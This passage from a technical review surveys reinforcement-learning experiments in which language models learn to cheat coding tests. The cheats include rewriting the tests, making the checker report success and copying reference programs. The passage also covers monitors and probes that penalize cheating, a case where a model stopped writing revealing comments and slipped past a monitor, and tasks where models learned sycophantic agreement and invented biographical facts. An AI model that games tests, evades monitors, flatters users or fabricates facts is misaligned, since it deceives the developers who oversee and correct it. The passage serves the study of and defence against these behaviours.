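These are averages over 16 runs (12 for the unpenalized model), measured on new problems between steps 20 and 120. The results fit the order of the rewards. An honest failure earns about 0, while a cheat that the monitor detects with full confidence still earns 0.5 under the lightest penalty, so training favors it over failing. At a penalty of 1, the two rewards are about equal. Raising the penalty further reduced cheating little. On training problems with correct tests only, a penalty of 2 cut cheating from 85 to 2.4 percent, and a penalty of 10 cut it to 4.7 percent.

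When the penalty barely outweighed the gain from cheating, the amount of cheating depended on training time and the quality of the monitor. Jiang and colleagues continued some runs with a penalty of 1. Between steps 260 and 360, the cheating rate was zero with their own monitor and 51 percent with a rival monitor trained on the same labels. At a penalty of 10, the choice of monitor mattered much less, and both kept cheating below 5 percent in the first 120 steps and near zero in the longer runs.

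### What strong penalties cost

In the most severe setting that Wong and colleagues tried, a graded penalty at double weight, the model stopped solving problems in 40 percent of runs and settled on useless answers, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. The researchers call this degeneration and count it as a failure. It was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in the paper's 670 training runs, two of which involved partial credit for passing some of the tests.

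False alarms from the monitor drove the collapse. In the run that the paper charts, nearly all the flagged answers were honest, and the collapse came at around step 250. A graded penalty lowers the reward of nearly every answer, and at double weight the average penalty was close to the whole reward for a correct program. Most of the variation in reward between answers then came from the monitor. When a group consisted mainly of failed programs that had been penalized, the occasional worthless answer that had not been penalized scored highest. Group normalization can give such an answer an advantage of up to +3.87 in a group of 16.

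Jiang and colleagues used a graded penalty that was five times heavier relative to the reward for passing, and honest passes more than tripled. Their monitor is probably the main reason. On new problems it caught about 92 percent of cheats and flagged 1 percent of other answers, so a severe penalty seldom fell on honest work. But their runs were mostly shorter, and at a penalty of 10 the share of honest passes was down to 20 percent between steps 260 and 360. The safe size of a penalty seems to depend on how often the monitor is wrong, though neither experiment varied false alarms while keeping the catch rate constant.

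Stronger pressure was also weakly associated with a change in the internal signals that the probes read. The researchers measured this change by giving the same answers to the original and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores. A more negative change means that the probe scores the answers as more innocent in the trained model. The change had a correlation of −0.24 with dominance, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. The researchers could not properly examine the effect of dominance for the judge, because its dominance never rose above 0.15.

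One run with the most sensitive threshold appeared to be a complete success, with no outbreak of hacking in 400 steps. The probe wrongly flagged about 60 percent of answers at the start and almost none by the end. But the share of hacks it caught in a fixed collection from other models had also fallen, from 89 to 48 percent. If the model had then started to hack, the probe would have missed about half the cases. Wong and colleagues did not train their corrected models further on other material, so the experiment measures suppression on new prompts but not whether it lasts.

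### Dropping flagged answers

Because a penalty can teach a model to avoid the monitor, an alternative is to drop flagged answers from training, which removes their rewards from the group's average and their influence on the update. With the probe, this completely prevented the change in internal signals, but some runs still learned to hack. With the judge, it worked no better than penalties.

When Wong and colleagues used a perfect monitor to drop every true hack from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack excludes answers that overwrite the tests but also solve the problem correctly, so these answers stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Failed attempts to overwrite the tests also stayed in, though without the reward for passing. Training therefore kept rewarding overwriting when it accompanied a correct solution, and a model that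 overwrites the tests every time will eventually do so with a wrong solution. A penalty instead lowers the probability of everything in the flagged answer, including the part it shares with similar answers. In the shorter 2025 runs with a perfect monitor, the hacking rate stayed near 0 percent with a penalty and was 0.9 percent with dropping.

Dropping has a second weakness when the monitor is inaccurate. If the monitor removes more than half of the answers, few are left to learn from, and any hack it misses makes up a large share of the update. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, hacks eventually made up most of the remaining answers. Across all monitors in that post, hacking passed 20 percent in four runs with dropping and in one with penalties. However, dropping left coding ability 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy. When the monitor flags an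 honest program by mistake, a penalty teaches the model to avoid good code, while dropping the program teaches it nothing.

The comparison is relevant to choosing between mild and strong corrections because dropping is close to the mildest response available. It removes the gain from hacking without penalizing the hack. This was enough in most runs with perfect detection, but it did not change the habits around the hack.

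### Easier problems

The difficulty of the training problems also affected how much correction the model needed. Wong and colleagues built two easier training sets of the same size, on which the original model solved 38 and 49 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent on the standard set. Without any monitor, six of ten runs on the easiest set learned to hack, compared with all ten on the standard set. That difference could be luck, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, a difference far too consistent to be chance. The easier sets also led to less hacking when monitors were used. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

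A likely reason is that correct answers compete with hacks for the same reward. With no monitor, the first hack in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 programs fail, +1.73 if three of them are correct, as on the standard set, and +0.88 if eight are correct, as on the easiest set. Training therefore reinforces a newly discovered hack about half as strongly on the easiest set as on the standard one. Easier problems also lower the penalty needed to make honesty more rewarding than hacking. At the probe's standard threshold, the break-even penalty is 5.8 for a model that solves 20 percent of problems and 3.7 for one that solves 49 percent.

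*Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write fast programs for graphics chips. The smaller models its developers tried first often copied the reference program instead of writing a new one. When a model couldn't produce a correct program, the copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, and normalization then reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable model, which reduced the copying but didn't end it, and added stricter checks that gave copied answers zero reward.

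Difficulty also affects cheating outside training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two classic puzzles with built-in ways to cheat, and most models cheated more as the games got harder. No rewards changed the models during the test, so competition within a group cannot be the whole explanation. Models seem to start training already more inclined to cheat when honest work fails.

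Wong and colleagues recommend easier training sets or a curriculum (a planned order of problems). Their experiment supports only easier training sets, because they changed the mix of problems and left the order random. In *SimHack* (2026), a study of how training choices affect when hacking starts, the common practice of ordering problems from easy to hard led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The suggested reason is that the hard problems then come all together, when few correct answers are left to compete with a hack. Hacking also began earlier when the model wrote more answers per prompt, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack that training can reinforce.

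### Medical advice and biographies

To see whether these lessons carry over, Wong and colleagues trained the same model on two other tasks. In the first, it answered patients' medical questions, each ending with a leading question that suggested a right or wrong diagnosis. The model learned to agree with patients more often, even though a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient received only 0.5. In the second task, it wrote one-paragraph biographies for a reward that weighted detail twice as heavily as accuracy. It learned to invent facts, and the share of its claims that a reference text supported fell from 23 to 11 percent while its score for detail tripled.

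The researchers compared the standard penalty with a revised set-up for each monitor. Every revision used a more sensitive threshold and easier problems. They also replaced the judge with a more capable one and switched the probe from penalizing answers to dropping them. They did not vary the penalty's weight, so these tasks provide evidence about detection and the form of the penalty, but not about its size.

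In the medical task, the standard probe had no effect. The revised probe lowered the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, but reduced medical accuracy by 1.2 points. The revised judge did about as well with no loss of accuracy. Part of the gain came from catching bad answers much more often, since the new threshold raised the probe's catch rate from 18 to 75 percent. It also raised the false alarm rate from 10 to 48 percent, which would be a serious problem if flagged answers were penalized but does less harm when the training code only drops them.

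Lowering the threshold gained little in the biography task. The probe's catch rate on test examples rose only from 62 to 68 percent, and it was about 30 percent on the inventions that appeared during training. The revised set-up reduced hacking by 9 points. Easier subjects and dropping did not contribute, since removing either made the result slightly better, unlike in the coding task. The revised judge eliminated the hack, a reduction of 86 points, and this required both the lower threshold and the better judge. The biographies were still less accurate than those of a model trained with a balanced reward, with 32 percent of claims supported compared with 49 percent.

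All three tasks use the same small model and a loophole the researchers understood in advance. They had labeled examples of each hack and used them to choose the revised thresholds in the medical and biography tasks. A developer who hasn't yet discovered a loophole has no such examples, and would have to set the threshold and penalty size without knowing how many hacks the monitor misses.

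## Raising the penalty for cheating, and when larger penalties backfire

Both coding experiments relied on a monitor to detect cheating, so a heavier penalty also meant a heavier penalty for honest programs that the monitor flagged by mistake. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem because their training code can recompute the arithmetic in each puzzle, which lets it penalize every cheat and no honest answer.

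### Penalties that leave cheating better than failing

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to cheat on these puzzles through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the about 1.2 percent that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned model almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning without a penalty made it cheat regularly within 100 steps. By the end, it cheated on 96 percent of puzzles, nearly always by making the checking function report success.

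With a penalty of p, an honest solution earns 1, a cheat earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0. Even under the largest penalty, 0.75, a cheat earns 0.25, which is more than a failure earns. All three penalties still held cheating below 20 percent, and the larger ones held it lower. Honest accuracy recovered and kept rising during training. Warnings in the prompt against tampering suppressed cheating faster but hurt accuracy more. Accuracy fell to zero under the stricter warning and settled at 40 to 50 percent under the milder one.

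A penalized cheat can beat a failure and still lose ground, because training compares it with the group average, which includes honest solutions. Take a group of eight answers with two honest solutions, four cheats and two failures. At a penalty of 0.25 each cheat earns 0.75 and the average is 0.625, so training encourages cheating. At 0.5 the cheats exactly match the average. At 0.75 they earn 0.25 against an average of 0.375, and training discourages them. In general, a cheat falls below the average if

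p > 1 − solve rate

where the solve rate is the share of the other answers that are correct. A penalty of 0.25 thus works only on puzzles that the model solves more than 75 percent of the time, while a penalty of 0.75 works on any that it solves more than 25 percent of the time. On a puzzle the model never solves, a single cheat among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65 at all three penalties.

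The benefit carried over to ordinary programming problems, where no penalty applied. Raising the penalty on the puzzles cut cheating on HumanEval from 38 percent, the rate without a penalty, to 15 percent, and on LeetCodeDataset from 14 to 3 percent. This is encouraging because the programming cheats took a different form from the ones penalized in training. But the model had barely begun to cheat when the penalties started, so the result shows that a penalty can keep a habit from forming and spreading, which is probably easier than removing an existing one.

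### Light penalties over longer training

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, cheating also earned more reward than failing under the lighter penalties, but results under those penalties diverged sharply with longer training. The monitor's score, between 0 and 1, set the fraction of the full penalty deducted from an answer's reward. With a full penalty of 0.5, cheating made up 81 percent of passing answers in the first 120 steps, and in the five runs that continued, it rose to 95 percent between steps 140 and 240. When the full penalty was 1, cheating's share started at 30 percent, fell to 0.7 percent over the same later steps, and then dropped to zero.

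The average rewards explain most of this. At a penalty of 0.5, a cheat still earned 0.56, while an honest pass earned 0.99 and a failure earned −0.08. If 30 percent of honest attempts pass, an honest attempt would earn about 0.24 on average, much less than a cheat. At a penalty of 1, a cheat earned only 0.11, less than the 0.26 or so that an honest attempt would earn. Some of the training problems had incorrect tests, and on those cheating still earned slightly more than failing, yet the model stopped cheating on new problems.

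One comparison doesn't fit the same arithmetic. At a penalty of 0.5, a rival monitor gave cheating answers lower scores, which left them with more of their reward, 0.66. The model trained with that monitor should have cheated more, but it cheated less. Between steps 140 and 240, it cheated on 41 percent of passing answers. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### When honest answers pay the penalty too

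Above a penalty of 1, the choice of monitor mattered more than the size of the penalty. The main monitor reads the internal activity the model produced while writing its program. The alternative is a self-report probe. After the program is written, the training code adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and a classifier reads the model's internal activity at that point. The table shows results between steps 260 and 360, from seven to ten runs per row.

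| Monitor | Full penalty | Cheats among passing answers | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main monitor | 2 | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| Main monitor | 10 | 0.6% | 24.3% |
| Self-report probe | 2 | 0.8% | 16.8% |
| Self-report probe | 10 | 0.6% | 6.2% |

Cheating had almost disappeared in every row, so the fivefold increase in the penalty gained very little. With the self-report probe, however, the heavier penalty came with a collapse in honest work. The model handed in an empty file 41 percent of the time at step 120, 74 percent at step 240 and 90 percent at step 360. With the main monitor, that rate stayed between about 17 and 26 percent, although one run in ten ended almost entirely in empty files.

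The probe gave honest programs small scores that still led to large losses. Late in the first 120 steps, with a penalty of 10, an honest passing program lost 1.99 on average, about twice the reward for passing. With the main monitor, the same kind of program lost 0.05. Most of the loss under the probe came from low scores multiplied by 10, since only 2.9 percent of honest passing programs scored above 0.5 and would count as false alarms in the usual sense.

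Two variations support this explanation. In one, Jiang and colleagues penalized only the part of a score above 0.5. Honest passes between steps 260 and 360 were 17 percent instead of 6, though cheating rose to 5 percent. In the other, they kept the penalty at 10 but refitted the probe on better labels, which counted failed attempts to cheat as cheating. Honest passes were 26 percent and cheating 0.5 percent, so a penalty of 10 was not too large in itself.

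Runs can also collapse without a penalty on cheating. In a smaller test with another model, Qwen3.5-4B, two of ten runs without one ended up solving almost nothing, compared with one of ten at a penalty of 10. The penalty raised the number of runs that worked and didn't cheat from one to seven.

These results suggest an upper limit on penalty size as well as a lower one. Suppose passing earns 1, honest attempts pass with probability s, and the full penalty is w. Let the monitor's score average c for cheats, h for honest attempts and 0 for empty files. Honest attempts then earn more than both alternatives if

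(1 − s) ÷ (c − h) < w < s ÷ h

With s = 0.3, c = 0.9 and h = 0.01, any penalty between about 0.8 and 30 makes an honest attempt the best choice. If h rises to 0.2, about the probe's average for honest passing programs at a penalty of 10, the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.5. With the same monitor and a more capable model (s = 0.6), the range widens to between about 0.6 and 3. Even on a problem that the model always solves, the upper limit at h = 0.2 is only 5. A penalty of 10 therefore makes an empty file better than an honest attempt on every problem, while a penalty of 2 does so only on hard problems.

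The formula is a rough guide because it compares average rewards, and because the monitor's scores change as the model changes. With the self-report probe at a penalty of 2, the average monitor score of an honest passing program rose from about 0.16 late in the first 120 steps to 0.37 in the longer runs. The same penalty can therefore be safe at the start of training and too large later.

Scores for cheats can also drift. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the monitor with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the model stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts. Between steps 121 and 240, 46 percent of its passing training answers were cheats, and the classifier scored 339 of the 344 shortcuts below 0.5. In the formula, c had fallen toward h, so no penalty would have been large enough. A classifier that also checked the code for the expected outputs worked much better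 at the same penalty, and the cheating rate on new problems was about 1 percent.

With an accurate monitor, a heavy penalty also worked on a larger model. With a monitor fitted to its own internal activity and a penalty of 10, Qwen3-14B cheated on 4 percent of passing answers, compared with 96 percent without a penalty. Honest passes rose from 4 to 38 percent of attempts. However, these runs lasted only 120 steps, and the damage from the self-report probe became severe only after that point.

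### Penalties that pile up

Small penalties can also add up to a large total. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to write social media posts about news articles. The reward depended on how closely a post resembled past posts that had done well, and typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

In the first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight answers to a prompt were the same and contained only the article's title and a link. One reading is that identical answers get identical rewards, so every advantage is zero and training can no longer move the model away from them. This is simpler than Krishnan and Evans's description of the model discovering that identical answers are safe.

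They added a penalty for answers that resembled each other. The model then began to repeat phrases within a single post, so they added penalties for repetition. With the existing penalties for copying the prompt and for empty posts, there were now five, each between 0.1 and 0.3. One clumsy post could trigger several at once and lose more reward than it could earn. The model began copying the prompt, and then reproducing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every task. It did so even though copying was also penalized, presumably because an original post risked a larger loss.

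Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and reworded the system prompt. They advise keeping the largest possible total penalty below half the typical reward. The case illustrates the danger but gives little support for that threshold, because they made several changes at once without a controlled comparison and their figures conflict. They give 0.85 both as the total that did the harm and as the total after the cut. With rewards of at most about 0.8, a total of 0.85 would also break their rule.

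In the approach known as evolving penalties (October 2026), the developer adds a specific penalty whenever training brings out a new fault. This is attractive because each penalty can have a narrow target, but the total penalty grows with each addition unless the developer reduces something else. Each new detector also makes its own mistakes, and an ordinary answer has to pass every detector. In the formula above, both effects raise the average penalty on acceptable work.

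The training of the language model MiMo-V2.6 (October 2026) strengthens the penalties on the faulty segments of an answer while holding the total negative pressure steady. Suppose a bad answer has 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1, and the fault lies in 100 of them. Training could concentrate the correction by giving those 100 tokens −4 each and the other 900 about −0.67. The sum is still −1,000, but the faulty segment gets four times the pressure and the rest gets a third less. This helps only if the training code finds the right segment. If it picks the wrong one, it penalizes acceptable text four times as heavily and the fault a third less.

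### Strict rules on length and format

Length penalties show how the shape of a penalty affects its severity. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The scoring ignored synonyms, so the model could list many near-equivalent words without penalty and improve its chance of matching the reference answer. To stop this, they multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as the list grows longer than the reference. If the reference has three words, naming a fourth removes half the reward under the strictest version, a quarter under the middle one and about a fifth under the loosest.

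All three versions ended the overlong lists. Lian and colleagues report that the strictest also caused "reward degradation", and they recommend the other two. Averaged over three runs, the strictest version scored 67.7 and the others about 68.0, compared with 68.4 in a single run without a penalty. These small differences are weak evidence of harm, but they show that making the penalty stricter than the middle version gained nothing.

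A multiplied penalty is also gentler than it looks, since it can't push a positive reward below zero. A partly correct answer that is too long still scores higher than an entirely wrong one, so the penalty never trains the model to sacrifice correctness. If every answer in a group has the same excess length, their rewards are all multiplied by the same factor, which group normalization cancels.

In another task, a much heavier penalty helped one of two models. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained the models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. A valid diagram earned between 0 and 1 for following the rules of the notation, being readable and matching the description. An invalid one received −1 in most set-ups and 0 in one. Without the penalty, Qwen 2.5 14B converged on a template,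 but the penalty made no measurable difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

Rombach and colleagues describe the penalty as an implicit way of preserving diversity in Qwen's output. Group normalization may explain why. Suppose a group of eight contains one invalid diagram, four that score 0.6 and three that score 0.8. If the invalid diagram receives 0, the advantages of the two kinds of valid diagram differ by 0.82. If it receives −1, the rewards are more widely spread and the difference shrinks to 0.35. Training then favors the highest-scoring style less strongly, so other styles can persist. This side effect was harmful in the coding task, where it weakened the incentive to solve the problem, but here it may have kept the model from settling too early on one good-looking layout.

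The penalty of 1 for an invalid diagram is about as large, relative to the available reward, as the total that Krishnan and Evans blame for their model's retreat, so size alone can't explain why one helped and the other did harm. A program checks each diagram against fixed rules, so a valid diagram is never penalized, however unusual it is. The rules also reject any diagram with fewer than two elements, so the model can't avoid the penalty with the nearest equivalent of an empty file. It has to produce a usable diagram, which is most of what the developer wants. The small model writing posts, by contrast, could avoid most of its penalties by copying text, which is worth nothing to a reader.

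## Training only on the model's own mistakes

The experiments described so far combined penalties with a reward for success, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalties. Zhu and colleagues separated the two by training one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. They compared both with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The experiment and its measure

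Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, on 7,500 high-school mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. The rewards-only run then discarded the wrong answers, and the penalties-only run discarded the right ones. Neither run could use normalization, because all of its remaining answers had the same reward.

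This experiment tests whether many equal, reliable penalties can improve a model without any reward for doing better. It does not vary the size or frequency of penalties, because every penalty had the same size and the program caught every wrong answer.

The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

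pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Zhu and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem and calculated pass@k, which is how often a random selection of k of them would include a right one. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but with ten attempts the first model is still at 50 percent and the second is at 99.9 percent. If training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256, the model has become more reliable on some problems and has lost the ability to solve others.

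| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

On the MATH test problems, penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO and PPO, although training never reinforced a right answer. They left pass@256 unchanged, while rewards alone lowered it by 5.7 points. The model trained on rewards alone was already worse than the untrained model at four attempts. On the harder problems of AIME 2025, penalties alone scored 53.3 percent at 256 attempts and rewards alone scored 43.3 percent, but the gap is only three problems because the competition has 30. With a single attempt, rewards alone were slightly ahead.

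After training with penalties only, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0 percent of the MATH test problems at the first attempt with its thinking mode off. Without extra training, it scores 94.5 percent with thinking mode on. This suggests that the model already had the ability, and that penalizing mistakes was enough to bring it out with thinking mode off. Training with rewards alone did not improve the model.

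### Why penalties can be enough

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 63 percent of attempts before training, so when training made wrong answers less likely, much of their probability moved to correct ones. Different correct methods became more likely together, which preserved the variety that pass@256 depends on. Rewarding a correct solution makes that solution more likely and every other answer less likely, including other correct ones.

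The penalties-only run also makes no update on a problem when all eight answers are right, while the rewards-only run keeps reinforcing the same solutions. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, stayed close to its original level in the penalties-only run and fell quickly in the rewards-only run.

Despite this contrast, the two methods produce the same update when averaged over very many fresh answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the fact that probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, the model rewrites the tests with probability 0.6, solves the problem honestly with probability 0.3 and gives up with probability 0.1. Rewarding only honest solutions raises their logit by 0.21 times the step size and lowers the other two by 0.18 and 0.03 times the step size. Penalizing only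 the other two answers changes the logits by the same amounts.

The differences arise because a real batch contains only a few answers to each problem, and because training often makes several updates on each batch. If right and wrong answers move the weights about equally far, then for a problem the model solves in 1.5 percent of attempts, the estimate of the average update has about 65 times as much variance with penalties alone as with rewards alone. At a solve rate of 63 percent, penalties alone give the less noisy estimate. Penalties alone should therefore work well on familiar tasks and badly on unfamiliar ones.

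### Other models and unfamiliar tasks

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two model families on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models could rarely solve. Each run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 300 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Untrained | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
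| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

In mathematics, penalties alone recovered most of the gain from full training. On the puzzles, penalties alone produced no gain, while rewards alone taught both models a good deal. When nearly every answer is wrong, the probability taken from one wrong answer goes mostly to other wrong answers. A rare right answer is much more informative, but training only on mistakes discards it. In a group of eight with one right answer, normalization gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38.

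Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work only where the model is already strong. Their results for Llama in mathematics fit this less well. They class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet penalties alone produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points that full training gained. Penalties alone may work even when a model is far from good at a task, as long as it has some right answers to shift probability toward.

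Training with penalties alone can also fail on a strong model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison of penalties alone, rewards alone and both together on three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in the original experiment, improved with penalties alone, though less than with both signals. A model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either signal alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and ended up producing garbled characters. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

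Garbled text has appeared in other training dominated by penalties. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes it in agents that answer questions by running a series of searches. If the final answer was wrong, GRPO penalized every step that led to it, including many correct searches. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, and the output eventually broke down into mixed letters and symbols, then into repeated words. Long answers make such misplaced penalties more likely, because a single penalty covers more good steps.

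Decugis and colleagues offer a mechanism. A penalty on one token slightly raises every other token, including thousands that make no sense in the context, and a reward slightly lowers them. These side effects cancel when penalties and rewards are balanced, but when penalties dominate, the nonsensical tokens all get a tiny, steady upward push, which Adam's rescaling can increase to an ordinary size.

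The outcome can also depend on chance. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs that weighted wrong answers more heavily and used identical settings. One stayed fairly stable, and the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

### Balancing penalties with rewards

Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, with performance under penalties alone declining noticeably over hundreds of updates. Their remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE, restores the rewards at one-tenth weight, so a right answer counts +0.1 and a wrong one −1. They did not see the decline with this method, which matched PPO's pass@1 of 76.6 and kept pass@256 at 96.7.

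The method weights each penalty ten times as heavily as each reward, but the overall imbalance is smaller when most answers are right. At a solve rate of 80 percent, the rewards have a total weight of 0.08 per answer and the penalties 0.20. Above about 91 percent, the rewards outweigh the penalties, so training shifts from removing mistakes toward reinforcing what works as mistakes become rare. Below that rate, penalties still dominate, so the push on nonsensical tokens that Decugis and colleagues describe should continue, but more weakly. Why a tenth of the reward is enough to prevent the decline remains partly unexplained.

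Tang and colleagues varied the balance more systematically on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying either the positive or the negative advantages by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Heavier penalties kept the output more varied but slowed learning, and heavier rewards did the reverse. Doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties, so only the ratio seemed to matter. This is to be expected with Adam, which cancels any factor common to all gradients. Penalties twice as heavy as rewards gave the best results on validation problems.

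They also ran Weighted-REINFORCE on all three models. It beat DAPO by about one percentage point on average across five tests, even on the two models that training with penalties alone had damaged or failed to improve. A small reward for success therefore seems to make penalty-heavy training work on a wider range of models.

The newest comparison, by Decugis and colleagues, is less favorable to heavy penalties. They doubled the weight of failures when training a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. On one set of new programming problems, pass@1 was 35.7 percent, compared with 37.4 percent for balanced training. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, it was 43.1 percent compared with 37.9 percent, but both AIME figures are uncertain by about 5 points. They recommend starting with balanced weights and making failures count more only if entropy collapses. They also found that higher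 entropy was not associated with more varied answers, so the high entropy that Zhu and colleagues observed does not by itself show that variety survived, and pass@256 is better evidence.

### Mistakes from an older copy of the model

The balance between rewards and penalties matters more when the mistakes are out of date. Generating answers is slow, so developers often train for many updates on answers from an earlier copy of the model. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) examines this case using a rule in which the advantage is the reward minus an adjustable baseline V. Raising the baseline puts more weight on penalties, and lowering it puts more weight on rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model only imitates right answers when the baseline is 0, and is only penalized for wrong answers when the baseline is 1.

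For a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, the average change in the logit of answer y is proportional to

μ(y) × (r(y) − V) − (R − V) × π(y)

where μ(y) is the answer's probability under the old copy, π(y) its probability under the current model, r(y) its reward and R the old copy's average reward. The first term never changes, because the old copy never changes. If V is below R, the second term works as a brake, since it grows as an answer becomes more likely and keeps one good answer from taking all the probability. At V = R the brake disappears, and the answer with the largest first term eventually crowds out the rest. Above R, the second term has the opposite sign and speeds up the concentration.

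The baseline does not affect the average update when the answers are fresh, but when they are old, a small change in the baseline can determine whether training succeeds. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1. Every 250 steps, they replaced the copy of the model that wrote the answers. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the group average, but training was stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower. For a group in which half the answers are right, that shift changes the advantages from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. Raising the baseline above the average made training collapse sooner, while lowering it too far slowed learning.

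*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) offers another interpretation of the same shift, in which adding 0.1 to every advantage is equivalent to adding a little imitation of all the old answers, right and wrong. This keeps the model close to the copy that wrote them, so the stability may come from the imitation as much as from weaker penalties. In a separate comparison on outdated answers, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average score of 48.4 for the asymmetric method and 46.4 for GRPO. The asymmetric method scored higher on four of the seven tests and lower on the other three, which come from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions.

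The disagreement about penalties may be partly explained by how old the answers were when the model trained on them. Zhu and colleagues split each batch of answers into four updates before generating new ones, and Tang and colleagues split theirs into sixteen. Penalizing a mistake that the model has just made is largely self-limiting, but it becomes less so with each further update from the same batch.

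### More convincing mistakes

Most of these experiments treat all wrong answers alike. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that a model learns more from a mistake that looks right. They trained a separate model to write such mistakes by reversing the usual reward, giving the most to well-organized, convincing solutions with wrong final answers. In one example, a scoring model rated the convincing wrong solution at +3.34, the correct solution at +3.21 and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13.

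Di and colleagues then used DPO to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected answers were the convincing mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by an average of 2.03 percentage points over seven tests. They also tried other ways of choosing the rejected answers, including using each model's own wrong answers, but only the convincing mistakes beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models.

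A convincing mistake shares most of its steps with a correct solution, so the two differ mainly at the step that went wrong. In the coding case, a program that looks legitimate but returns a few stored outputs might be a more useful example than one that openly rewrites the tests. The gain from convincing mistakes is small, though, and may not be due only to their quality, since they came from a different model than the ordinary mistakes. The result is also weak evidence about penalties used alone, because DPO raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one.

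### From wrong answers to bad habits

These experiments give reasonable support for using many moderate penalties on fresh mistakes, with some reward for success, when the model already gives a fair share of good answers. They provide little evidence that mild penalties work better than harsh ones. Zhu and colleagues used one penalty size throughout, and Tang and colleagues found that the size mattered only relative to the rewards. Neither group trained the corrected models on other material to see whether the mistakes came back.

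Wrong answers to MATH problems are varied and earn no reward, whereas rewriting the tests is a single strategy that earlier training has rewarded, and a model may prefer it on almost every problem. Suppose the model chooses only between a bad answer and a good one, and training takes the same on-policy steps of 0.5 as in the earlier arithmetic. A good answer that starts at a probability of 60 percent reaches 90 percent in about 11 steps, but one that starts at 2 percent takes nearly 60 steps to reach 50 percent. Rewarding the good answer would be equally slow on average. Training the model to imitate supplied answers avoids the delay because the model doesn't have to produce a good answer first.

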